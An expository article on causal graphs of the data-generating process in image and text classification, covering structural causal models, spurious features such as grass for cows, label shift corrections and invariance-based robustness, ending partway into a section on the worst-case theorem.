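# Causal graphs of the data-generating process in classification and their bearing on robustness

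## Causal graphs, interventions and latent factors

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, such as the species of an animal or the brightness of the light on it, and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. Economists and epidemiologists use causal models to work out what a policy or a treatment would do. Machine learning researchers draw causal graphs for datasets, mostly to predict which changes in the world will make a trained classifier fail.

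Classification means assigning an input to one of a fixed set of labels: a photograph to "cow" or "camel", a scan to "tumour" or "no tumour". A classifier learns the task from examples that already carry labels. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), searches a family of functions for the one with the lowest average error on those examples:

R_emp(f) = (1/m) Σ c(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

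Here m is the number of examples and c is the loss for answering f(xᵢ) when the true label is yᵢ. A low error on old examples matters only if it carries over to new ones. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) sets out the theory of when it does. With enough examples and a family of functions that is not too flexible, the two errors are close. The proof relies on all examples, old and new, being drawn independently from the same distribution. Data from a new hospital or country can break that condition, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

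The standard example is a cow in an unusual setting. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. It tagged a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with confidence 0.99, but for two pictures of cows by the sea, the top five tags included "water" and "beach" and not "cow". Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this into a thought experiment that later papers often reuse. Most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network can label nearly all of them correctly by calling green landscapes cows and beige landscapes camels, but it then fails on a cow standing on sand.

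Beery and colleagues also measured the effect, using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of test images from those sites and 41.04% of images from nine new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the surroundings matter, but the error rate still more than doubled at new sites. A cropped picture keeps some of the ground, the lighting and the camera's peculiarities. These results are for 2018 networks, but research on the problem continues. *WildIng* (2026) studies it across continents, with pictures from the African savanna and the American Southwest.

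Each camera site is an *environment*, a setting that produces data with its own distribution. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the one met in use. Grass is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in training through a relation that can weaken or reverse later. Arjovsky and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one that nobody expects to hold in the future as it held in the past. Calling a correlation spurious is therefore partly a claim about the future, which pooled data alone cannot settle. Data from several environments provide some evidence. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the relation already differs between environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of Ireland, where most cows stand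 on grass, and India, where many more walk on city streets.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the "parents" of Xᵢ, its direct causes. Uᵢ is a noise term that covers chance and all unmeasured factors. The function fᵢ is deterministic. The sign := means assignment, as in a programming language, and works in only one direction. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates this with an espresso machine, where the boiler pressure determines the gauge reading but forcing the gauge to zero does not change the pressure.

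A small model of the cow problem needs three equations:

- Region := pasture or desert, on the toss of a fair coin.
- Animal := cow with probability 0.9 in pasture and 0.1 in desert, otherwise camel.
- Grass := present in pasture, absent in desert.

To write the second equation in strict form, let the noise term U be a random number between 0 and 1. In pasture, the animal is a cow if U is below 0.9, and in desert, it is a cow if U is below 0.1. Running the model means drawing the noise first, then computing each variable after its parents.

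Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph of the model, here animal ← region → grass. Two assumptions usually come with it. The arrows never form a loop, and the noise terms are independent of one another. (If two noise terms moved together, some unmeasured variable would be acting on two nodes at once, and it ought to be in the graph.) Under both assumptions the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

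p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | paᵢ)

In the cow example, the joint distribution factorizes as P(region) × P(animal | region) × P(grass | region). Each factor is a *mechanism*, which describes how one variable is generated. The same distribution can be factorized in other ways, for instance starting from P(grass), but those factors need not correspond to any process in the world.

The graph remains an assumption, because a set of photographs doesn't include the causal arrows. Someone who knows how the photographs were produced has to supply them. *Causality matters in medical imaging* describes this as a strength of the method, since a diagram lets other people examine and dispute the assumptions.

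### Seeing and doing

An intervention replaces one equation of the model and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose someone lays turf under every animal, in pasture and desert alike. The third equation becomes Grass := present, and the arrow from region to grass disappears. The notation for this is do(grass).

Now compare the chance of a cow when an observer happens to see grass with the chance of a cow when someone has put the grass there:

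- Seeing: P(cow | grass) = P(pasture | grass) × 0.9 + P(desert | grass) × 0.1 = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9
- Doing: P(cow | do(grass)) = P(pasture) × 0.9 + P(desert) × 0.1 = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The two lines differ only in how they weight the regions. Natural grass is evidence of pasture, where cows are found. Turf shows only that someone laid it, and laying it does not change whether an animal is a camel or a cow.

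The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is therefore right 90% of the time when the ground cover follows the region. If a coin toss decides whether each animal stands on turf or sand, the rule's accuracy falls to 50%. If farmers restock the land so that cows make up 10% of the animals in pasture and 90% of those in desert, it falls to 10%. Restocking is also an intervention, because it changes the equation for the animal. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues distinguish such *soft* interventions, which alter an equation, from *hard* ones, which set a variable to a constant.

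The grass rule still works in the setting where it was learned. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of two genes that correlate equally well with a trait, where one gene causes the trait and the other only shares a cause with it. Both genes are good predictors of the trait in observational data, but only knocking out the causal gene changes the trait.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph also shows which variables should be statistically independent, and under what conditions. We can find these independencies by following the *paths* between two variables, in either direction along the arrows, and examining each node on the way. Each of these nodes fits one of three local patterns.

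In a **chain**, one variable acts on another through a third, as in rainfall → grass → green pixels. Pictures of wet places are greener. Among scenes with the same amount of grass, though, knowing the rainfall doesn't help predict the colour, because rainfall affects the colour only through the grass.

In a **fork**, one variable causes two others, as in animal ← region → grass. The two effects correlate, but the correlation vanishes once the region is known. A country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel prizes per head probably correlate for this reason, with economic conditions causing both.

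By contrast, conditioning on a **collider**, a common effect of two variables, can make independent causes dependent. Suppose a brown blotch appears in a photograph exactly when the scene contains a camel or a rock, and that camels and rocks occur independently, each in half of all scenes. Across all photographs, finding a rock gives no information about camels. Among photographs with a blotch, the chance of a camel is 2/3. If there is also a rock, the chance falls to 1/2, because the rock already explains the blotch. If there is no rock, it rises to 1.

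The general rule is called *d-separation*. A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, the graph implies that they are independent given that set. If any path is open, they can be correlated.

Colliders matter in image classification because the image is a common effect of the animal and the background, and a classifier always works from the image. Even when backgrounds are assigned at random, knowing the background can help to interpret an ambiguous shape. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe the same effect in film reviews. If an actor appears in good comedies and in bad films of every other genre, the actor's name in a review links the rating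 to the genre. They say that whether a classifier should use such a link is a judgement about the application.

### Three ways to get the same correlation

According to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, two variables that correlate do so because one causes the other or because something else causes both. That covers a whole population. A dataset is a sample, and the sampling can introduce correlations of its own. Since grass does not turn animals into cows, three explanations remain for cows on grass:

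- **The label causes the attribute.** A researcher cuts animals out of photographs and pastes them onto new backgrounds, giving grass to nine cows in ten and to one camel in ten.
- **A confounder causes both.** This is the region in the model above.
- **Selection.** Cows and camels wander over grass and sand at random, so that all four combinations are equally common. A picture editor keeps every cow on grass and every camel on sand, but only one in nine of the pictures that look odd.

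If the first case has equal numbers of cows and camels, all three cases produce exactly the same table: 45% cows on grass, 45% camels on sand, and 5% each of the odd pairs. No amount of data on animals and ground cover alone can therefore distinguish them. An experiment could do so by putting a cow in every scene and recording how often there is grass. Grass would still appear in 90% of scenes made by the researcher with the scissors, but in only 50% under the region model. With the wandering animals, it would appear in 50% of the pictures before they pass through the editor and 90% afterwards.

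Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, classify several real datasets by the relation between the label and an attribute. Waterbirds, a test set, pairs pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds according to the label, so the label causes the background. They put the negation words in MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, in the same class, because labelling a pair as a contradiction tends to result in words like "not". For FMoW, a collection of satellite images labelled by land use, they treat the region of the world as confounded with the label, because some regions are easier to collect from and certain labels are over-represented there. Veitch and colleagues give an example of selection. Suppose a training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies have that many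 but only excellent horror films do, so that horror is associated with quality in the dataset.

These assignments involve judgement. Kaur and colleagues reject selection for the satellite images because nobody chose pictures by their label, but one could fairly call uneven collection a kind of selection. The cow example is similarly ambiguous. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the pastures to selection bias, whereas in the model above they depend on region. Statistical tests can sometimes show which assignment is right, if the data come from several environments and include all the relevant attributes. In the more general case that Kaur and colleagues consider, where the environments also differ in the features that cause the label, the data cannot show which is right, so a person has to decide.

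Some selection is harmless. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* considers a program that predicts tumour volume from CT scans. If a clinic discards noisy scans, the mix of images changes, but the relation between an image and the tumour volume does not. This is called covariate shift.

### From pixels to latent factors

So far, we have treated "grass" as a binary variable that we can observe directly. A real classifier instead receives a grid of numbers, and those numbers make poor nodes for a causal graph.

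One problem with drawing a causal graph over pixels is that a pixel has no fixed meaning. The pixel in row 40, column 90 may show an ear in one photograph and sky in the next. Neighbouring pixels correlate strongly, but only because they usually show the same object; painting one black does not change the others. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) also points out that pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than causing them. It must be possible to manipulate a cause and its effect at least partly separately, and nobody can alter the horns in a picture without altering its pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues call it "awkward" to assume a meaningful causal graph over pixels. Kamath and colleagues agree, but add that such assumptions might still hold for the underlying hidden variables.

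Those hidden variables are the *latent factors*: properties of the scene and the camera that nobody recorded but that determined the picture. With them the graph for the cows becomes

- region → animal → shape → image
- region → background → image
- time of day → lighting → image
- camera → image

and all the pixels together form a single node at the end. (The arrow from animal to shape takes the species as given. Where annotators look at a shape and write down a label, an arrow the other way may be the better description.)

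The last equation in such a model describes the physics of taking a photograph. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) describes the factors as coming together in a scene, with the reflected light then passing through a camera. Breaking part of the camera's sensor is an intervention that changes the image but not the scene or the label. Swapping the object in front of the lens can change both the image and the label.

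How many factors to include depends on which changes the analyst is worried about. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) lists time of day, weather and location, then the sensor's exposure and ISO setting, then white balance and compression. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) adds distracting objects that may hide the object of interest, and a rendering step that can alter the image after the sensor captures it. For camera traps, the analyst would want a node for the type of flash, since some of the cameras in the study by Beery and colleagues used infrared and others white light.

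The drawback is that the graph now consists largely of variables that no dataset contains. These are hard to recover from images, and *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still describes learning such variables from raw observations as a central problem for artificial intelligence.

### Independent mechanisms

A causal graph helps with distribution shift only if part of it stays the same under the shift. The basis for assuming this is the *principle of independent mechanisms*, which holds that the processes in a causal model are separate modules, so changing one does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate it with altitude and temperature. The distribution of city altitudes differs between countries, but the physics that makes high places colder is the same everywhere, so the mechanism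 P(temperature | altitude) should carry over from one country to another.

A further assumption, the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, holds that real changes usually affect only a few mechanisms at a time. The cow example shows why the direction of the factorization matters here. If photographers spend more time in the pastures, so that 80% of pictures come from there instead of 50%, only P(region) changes in the causal factorization, while P(animal | region) and P(grass | region) stay the same. In the opposite factorization, P(animal) × P(region | animal), every number changes. The share of cows rises from 0.5 to 0.74, the chance that a cow is in pasture from 0.9 to 0.97, and the chance that a camel is in pasture from 0.1 to 0.31. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) gives this as a main argument for the efficiency of causal models,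 since only the affected part needs adapting after a shift, whereas a non-causal model may need retraining throughout.

The same calculation predicts when the classifier will fail. Sending the photographers elsewhere leaves P(cow | grass) at 0.9, so the grass rule still works, but restocking the land or laying turf makes it fail. All three changes are distribution shifts. We can tell which ones will harm the classifier from the causal graph, if it is correct, but not from accuracy on the training data.

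Sparsity is by far the weaker of the two assumptions. It is a claim about what tends to happen, and camera traps are a hard case for it. Beery and colleagues describe how sites can differ in their plants and animals, how common each species is, clutter, weather, camera type and camera angle. Moving to a new site may therefore change many of the model's equations at once. The mechanisms can still be independent, but an analyst who assumes that only one has changed will be wrong.

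## Whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label

In the graph for the cows, an arrow runs from the animal to the picture. But a training set represents the animal only by a label, a word or number that somebody recorded, and researchers disagree about where the label belongs in the graph. The direction of the arrow between label and picture determines which parts of the distribution should stay the same after a shift.

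Handwritten digits are the usual example. The best-known collection, MNIST, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 public test images, each showing a digit from 0 to 9 and paired with the correct label. Researchers have defended three different causal graphs for data like these.

### Three graphs for one set of digits

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) draw the causal arrow from label to image for handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention causes the hand movements that produce the image. A digit classifier therefore infers a cause from its effect, which they call *anticausal* prediction, as opposed to *causal* prediction, which infers an effect from its cause. They note that anticausal prediction is ubiquitous in machine learning, though it may seem unnatural. Diagnosis is another example, since diseases cause symptoms.

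The history of MNIST supports this graph. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes how the US standards agency NIST gathered the handwriting from Census Bureau staff and high school students. Each writer received a form with entries for 130 digits, thirteen of each. Presumably the form specified which digit to write, in which case the label existed before the image. If the form had specified a 4 instead of a 7, the image would have been different, but smudging the image afterwards would not have changed the digit specified on the form.

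Arjovsky and colleagues put the opposite case in a dialogue at the end of their paper on invariant risk minimization, a training method for data from several environments. Irma, a fictional graduate student, recalls the digit argument from a lecture by Schölkopf. Her friend Eric thinks that in most supervised learning the image causes the label, because people look at pixels and produce annotations that the machine has to imitate. Datasets often use several annotators per image, which makes the label close to a deterministic function of the image. If annotators everywhere follow the same process, P(label | image) is stable, and Irma concludes that ordinary training then has a great chance of succeeding. But she also gives a counterexample, an X-ray whose label comes from a tumour biopsy on the same patient rather than from someone looking at the X-ray.

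In the remaining graph, neither the image nor the label causes the other. Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, imagine a photographer who takes a picture and labels it. Intervening on the image by breaking the camera sensor, as described earlier, doesn't change the label, and intervening on the label by distracting the photographer into writing the wrong one doesn't change the image.

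In one proposed causal graph, latent factors in the scene cause both the image and the label, because only a change to the scene itself, such as a different object, affects both. These factors are divided into a *semantic* part s, such as the object's shape, which affects both the image and the label, and a *variation* part v, such as the background, which affects only the image. An undirected line joins s and v because they are correlated without either causing the other. For example, desks tend to appear in workspaces, but moving a desk into a bedroom does not turn the bedroom into a workspace.

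All three graphs could describe a set of digits, depending on how somebody collected it:

| Graph | How the digits come about | If someone alters the label | If someone alters the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label → image | A form prescribes each digit | The image changes | The label stays |
| Image → label | Annotators read finished images | The image stays | The label changes |
| Label ← intention → image | Writers choose a digit, draw it and note which it was | The image stays | The label stays |

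With suitable functions and noise, each of the three graphs can produce the same joint distribution of images and labels. We therefore cannot tell from labelled digits alone which graph is right, just as we could not tell from a table of animals and ground cover why the cows stood on grass.

### Which label, and who recorded it

Much of this disagreement is about the word "label". Schölkopf and colleagues mean what the writer intended, and Eric means what an annotator typed. Both can appear in a single graph:

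true label → factors → image → recorded label

Liu and colleagues reject this chain, in which a transmitted label causes the image and the image causes a received label, as in a communication channel. If the label in the dataset is the transmitted one, then adding noise to the labels should change the objects and their photographs, which is absurd. If it is the received one, then the image causes the label, which their broken-sensor argument was supposed to rule out. They also object that the true label is never observed, since nobody can tell from the dataset alone which entries are mistakes. Finally, the chain makes the two labels independent given the image, so modelling one does not help to predict the other from the image.

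Their first objection seems right, but the second depends on who does the labelling. The photographer sees the object directly, while an annotator who receives the file sees only the picture. If a faulty sensor has made a 3 look like a 5, the annotator will probably record a 5. Liu and colleagues reply that people take in the shape immediately on seeing an image, so the label still comes from the shape. But the annotator takes in the shape as it appears in the picture, and a broken camera can change that. For photographs that strangers label over the internet, the chain seems to describe the process better than Liu and colleagues allow.

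Text datasets raise the same problem, but it is often easier to resolve there. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, treat the variable that came first as the cause, provided that someone produced the second one from it. For SQuAD, a dataset of questions about passages, annotators read a passage and wrote a question to fit an answer in it, so the answer caused the question. Natural Questions, another question-answering dataset, started from search queries, and the answers came afterwards. A system that predicts answers is therefore doing anticausal prediction on SQuAD and causal prediction on Natural Questions. Researchers often merge such datasets without considering this difference. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) recommends annotating the causal direction when collecting new data.

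The same advice would apply to medical images. Two hospitals could use the same column heading for different kinds of label, with one recording a radiologist's reading, which is an effect of the scan, and the other a biopsy result, which is not.

### What each arrow predicts under a shift

Let X be the image and Y the label, and let a prime mark the distribution at deployment. Under the principle of independent mechanisms, a change in the distribution of a cause should not change the mechanism that produces its effect.

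If X causes Y, the causal factorization is P(X) × P(Y | X). When the mix of images changes, the relation between image and label should stay the same:

P′(Y | X) = P(Y | X)

This is covariate shift, as in the clinic that discards its noisy scans. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that the equation doesn't mean the trained classifier can be left unchanged. With limited data, training may favour a simple function that fits well where the old images were common but badly where the new ones are.

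If Y causes X, the causal factorization is P(Y) × P(X | Y). When the mix of classes changes, each class should still produce the same sort of image:

P′(X | Y) = P(X | Y)

The usual name for this is *label shift* or *prior probability shift*. A classifier needs P(Y | X), which in this graph is not a mechanism. Bayes' rule gives it as

P′(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P′(Y) / Σ P(X | y) P′(y)

with the sum running over all classes y. The class proportions P′(Y) appear in the formula, so the best answer for a given image can change even though nothing about the images of any class has changed.

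Wagstaff assembled 10,000 valid US ZIP codes from the NIST digits and found that 8 and 9 were particularly under-represented. A handwritten digit that looks halfway between a 3 and an 8 is therefore more likely to be a 3 on an envelope than on a NIST form, where writers produced both equally often.

Schölkopf and colleagues use a numerical example to show why the backward relation, from effect X to cause Y, is awkward. Suppose X = Y + noise, with Y uniform between −1 and 1 and the noise uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 (the ranges are only for illustration). The average X for a given Y is Y, a straight line. The average Y for a given X follows the same line while X lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then bends to half the slope, because Y must stay between −1 and 1. If Y instead ranges from −2 to 2, the bends move out to −1.5 and 1.5. This change leaves the forward relation the same but requires refitting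 the backward one. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore advise modelling P(X | Y) first and then applying Bayes' rule, which is the idea behind generative classifiers.

The direction of the arrow does not guarantee that only one factor will change. In an early evaluation of 46 classifiers on the NIST data, the high school students' digits were significantly harder to classify than the Census employees' digits. According to Wagstaff, the two groups differed demographically, and the organizers also used different methods to cut the digits out of the forms. Here P(X | Y) changed, although the label plausibly caused the image in both groups. The arrow shows which factors can change separately, but we still have to find out which ones did.

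With a common cause, neither conditional distribution is safe. Liu and colleagues assume that p(image | s, v) and p(label | s) stay the same across domains and that only the joint distribution of s and v changes. P(image | cow) then averages over all the backgrounds on which cows appear, so it changes when more cows go to the beach. P(cow | image) changes too, if the image is ambiguous. A scrawl that could be a 3 or a 5 has two possible explanations, and the choice between them depends on how common each is. (Whether data can separate s from v at all is a further problem, for which they prove a theorem under certain conditions.)

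Ambiguity matters a good deal in this dispute. If every image has only one possible label, P(Y | X) is always 0 or 1, and changing the class proportions does not affect it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the covariate shift assumption then holds even when the label causes the image. Eric and Schölkopf would make the same prediction for a sharp photograph in which a cow fills the frame, but they would differ on blurred photographs, faint shadows on X-rays and symptoms that several diseases share.

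### Label shift in numbers

Suppose a disease causes a sign, such as a shadow on a scan, in 80% of sick people, and the sign also appears in 20% of healthy people. A hospital trains a classifier on 1,000 people, half of them sick. A screening programme then uses it on 1,000 people, 10% of whom are sick.

| | Sick with the sign | Healthy with the sign | P(sick given the sign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 50% sick | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 400/500 = 0.80 |
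| Screening, 10% sick | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 80/260 = 0.31 |

The disease produces the sign as often as before, but most people with the sign are now healthy. A classifier that still outputs a 0.80 probability of disease for them is badly overconfident. For people without the sign, the probability falls from 0.20 to 0.03.

Correcting the classifier does not require retraining. Multiply each old probability by the ratio of the new class proportion to the old one, then rescale so that the results sum to 1:

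- Sick: 0.80 × (0.10 / 0.50) = 0.16
- Healthy: 0.20 × (0.90 / 0.50) = 0.36
- P′(sick | sign) = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31

This is Bayes' rule with the old proportions divided out. It also works for a neural network if the network's outputs are accurate probabilities for the population it was trained on.

Accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. The rule "sick if the sign is present" is right for 80% of people in both populations. In the screening programme, though, answering "healthy" every time is right for 90%, and the corrected classifier does exactly that, because both of its probabilities are now below one half. (A clinic that worries more about missed cases than false alarms would set a lower threshold, and for that it needs the corrected probabilities.)

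The correction needs the new prevalence, which is often unknown. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate it from unlabelled cases. The rule flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, and under label shift those two rates carry over to the new population. Suppose it flags 26% of the people screened. If q is the unknown share of sick people, then

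0.26 = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)

and so q = 0.10. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. The method tolerates a biased or inaccurate classifier, but it needs training examples from every class that appears later, and the classifier must respond differently to different classes. A rule that flagged half of the sick and half of the healthy would say nothing about q. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) takes another route. It first calibrates the predictions, so that a stated 70% is right about 70% of the time, and then adapts them to the new class proportions with an iterative maximum-likelihood procedure.

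All of this assumes that the disease causes the sign. Suppose the "sign" were instead an exposure that causes the disease, and that at the hospital, as before, 80% of exposed people and 20% of the rest are sick. The share of people with the exposure again falls from 50% to 26%. The risk for an exposed person is still 80%, so the prevalence is now 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2, or about 36%. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, but they imply that 10% of people are sick if the disease causes the sign and 36% if the exposure causes the disease. Choosing between these estimates requires either knowledge of how the disease works or some new labels.

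The causal direction can easily become unclear, as it does in an example from Lipton and colleagues. They consider a classifier that detects pneumonia in X-rays. It was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease, but in January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. They justify assuming label shift by saying that diseases cause symptoms. But the labels record whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. If physicians had made the diagnosis from the X-ray, the image would have caused the label, and the argument would hold only to the extent that their diagnoses tracked the disease.

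### A test with unlabelled data

The direction of the arrow also affects whether *semi-supervised learning* should work, which researchers can check without a distribution shift. This method adds unlabelled inputs to a small labelled training set so that a better estimate of P(X) might improve the estimate of P(Y | X). If X causes Y, the unlabelled inputs should not help, because the distribution of the cause contains no information about the mechanism that produces the effect. If Y causes X, they may help. For example, images of the ten digits form ten clusters, and a learner that has found the clusters needs only a few labels to match each one to its digit.

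Schölkopf and colleagues tested this against other researchers' published results. They sorted the datasets into three groups: those whose inputs mainly caused the target, those with at least one input that was an effect of the target or shared a hidden cause with it, and those that were unclear.

- In a comparison of 11 semi-supervised methods on eight benchmark datasets, the methods did not significantly improve accuracy on the one causal dataset. They helped on most of the anticausal or confounded ones.
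- On 26 datasets from a public repository, a method called self-training did not significantly reduce the error on the three causal datasets, but it did on several of the anticausal or confounded ones.
- On 31 regression datasets, unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal cases (p = 0.0156). For the nine causal ones there was usually little improvement (p = 0.6523).

The regression result is the most convincing of the three. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted those datasets before the analysis, and 0.0156 is the lowest p-value this kind of two-sided test can give with seven datasets. There is much less evidence on the causal side. One, three and nine datasets cannot establish that unlabelled data never help there, and a high p-value is not evidence of no effect. Schölkopf and colleagues also acknowledge that the sorting was subjective and call the analysis preliminary.

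Jin and colleagues later carried out a much larger review for language tasks, covering over 100 published results on semi-supervised learning and 30 on domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model to a new source of data. The theory predicts that unlabelled data should help more in anticausal tasks, and that adaptation should be easier in causal ones, where P(Y | X) stays the same. Jin and colleagues found the published results consistent with both predictions. They also note that the independence assumption is only approximate for human behaviour. For example, a teacher who knows the class may adjust a question to the pupil answering it. Schölkopf is a co-author of both reviews, so a replication by an unconnected group would be useful.

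This test is also relevant to Eric's argument. If the causal graph for annotated photographs were only image → label, unlabelled photographs should not improve a classifier. They could improve it if the graph were true label → image → annotator's label, because the true label would have influenced the images themselves.

### Objects and their contexts in photographs

The datasets in those reviews mostly had inputs that a person could name and sort. In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) looked for traces of causal direction in photographs. They asked what would happen to a scene if someone removed an object. If a car is crossing a bridge, the bridge would remain without the car, but the car could not be there without the bridge. In that sense, the bridge causes the presence of the car.

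"Discovering Causal Signals in Images" classifies image features in two independent ways. *Object features* respond mostly to the area inside a box drawn around the object, and *context features* to the area outside it. *Causal features* cause the object to be present, as asphalt does for a car, and *anticausal features* are there because the object is, as wheels are. The paper predicts that anticausal features will mostly be object features, since many effects of an object are its own parts. It predicts no such link between causal features and context features, because an object's surroundings contain effects, such as a car's shadow, as well as causes.

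To find the direction, they trained a neural network on artificial scatterplots in which they knew which variable was the cause. The shape of such a plot can indicate the direction. In the example X = Y + noise above, the spread of X is the same for every value of Y, but the spread of Y shrinks towards the extreme values of X. On a standard collection of 100 real cause-and-effect pairs from outside computer vision, the network gave the right direction for 79%, compared with 75% for the previous best method.

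Lopez-Paz and colleagues next took 99,309 photographs and 20 categories of object, such as cats, buses and chairs. One network computed 512 feature scores for each photograph, and a second network used those features to score the 20 categories. For each pair of a feature and a category, the direction-finding network predicted which was the cause. The researchers then blacked out either the object or its surroundings and measured how much each feature score changed.

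In all 20 categories, the top 1% of anticausal features depended more on the object than the top 1% of causal features did. If each category were a fair coin toss, the probability of this would be about one in a million. With the top 20% of features, the pattern held in 16 of 20 categories. As expected, there was no consistent link between causal features and context. The pattern for objects disappeared when ordinary correlation replaced the network used to infer causal direction.

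This evidence is clever but rather indirect. One per cent of 512 features is only about five per category. The 20 categories share the same features and many of the same photographs, so their results are not independent, and "one in a million" overstates the certainty. Both sets of scores also come from neural networks, so conclusions about real cars and wheels depend on the scores tracking those objects closely. In a preliminary run on pairs of objects, the strongest relations included "bus causes car" and "television causes sofa". One can think of an explanation for the second, but it is hard to know whether it is true.

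Still, the result fits the view that a recognizable object produces its visible parts. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest that anticausal features may therefore help locate objects robustly across contexts.

### What "causal feature" can mean

That suggestion conflicts only in wording with the usual advice to rely on causal features, because "causal feature" has at least four meanings, depending on the graph.

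If the image causes the label, a causal feature is whatever in the picture makes the annotator choose that label. One can test whether a feature is causal by editing it and asking the annotator to label the picture again. Lopez-Paz and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind, which looked for pixel manipulations that change the label. By this definition, the background is also a causal feature if annotators use it to identify a distant animal.

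If the label causes the image, no feature of the image causes the label. For example, drawing a bar through a 7 does not change which digit the writer intended. The term "causal feature" must then refer to an effect of the label, such as the strokes of the digit, as opposed to the colour of the paper.

If latent factors cause both the image and the label, the causal feature is the semantic factor s, such as the shape of the photographed object. This factor is a cause of the label but isn't part of the image. A classifier can only estimate it from the pixels, and the estimate may partly depend on the background.

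Lopez-Paz and colleagues use "causal features" to mean the causes of an object's presence in the scene. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) gives the same definition and equates these with causes of the class label. Under this definition, the road is a causal feature of a car and the wheels are not. People who recommend causal features for recognizing objects usually mean features like the wheels. A classifier built on causal features in the sense defined here would look for roads, which is the same mistake as recognizing cows by the grass.

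*Anticausal* describes the direction of prediction, from effect to cause. *Spurious* describes a relation that may not last. *Anticorrelated* only means that one quantity tends to be low when the other is high. Predicting "car" from wheels is anticausal but dependable. The backgrounds in the Waterbirds training pictures are both anticausal and spurious, because researchers chose them according to the label and could have chosen differently. Grass is spurious but not anticausal if the region causes both the grass and the cows. Sand is anticorrelated with cows in the training pictures, so it is as useful to a classifier as grass and as risky to rely on.

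The sign of disease is a borderline case of a spurious feature. P(sick | sign) fell from 0.80 to 0.31, so on a literal reading the sign was spurious because its relation to the disease weakened. But the disease still produced the sign in 80% of sick people, and knowing the new prevalence was enough to correct the classifier. No such correction can fix a classifier that relies on grass once a coin toss decides which images contain it, because grass then appears equally often with cows and camels.

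## Why a classifier should rely on causes, and when that holds

The advice to build classifiers on causes of the label rests on a theorem with two parts. The first is that the relation between a quantity and its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with realizing this in 1943. The second, newer part is that a predictor built on those causes has the smallest worst-case error, provided the changes are of the right kind.

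### The worst-case theorem

Let Y be the quantity to predict, Z the observed features, f_θ a predictor with parameters θ, and ℓ the loss. Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, stated the result for linear models. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, restate it as

θ_causal = arg min_θ sup_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(Z))]

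Here 𝒬 contains every environment that someone could create by setting all the features to fixed values, however extreme, without changing Y's own equation. The formula finds the highest average loss in any of these environments for each θ ("sup" is in effect the maximum), then selects the θ for which that loss is lowest. The resulting predictor copies Y's structural equation and ignores every feature that is not a direct cause.

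The theorem assumes that the features include all direct causes of Y, and that new environments change the features but not how Y responds to its causes. Estimating the causal predictor with an ordinary regression on those causes also requires that no hidden confounder links them to Y.

Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, give a short proof that also covers nonlinear relations. They write Y = f_causal(Z) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ², and use squared error.

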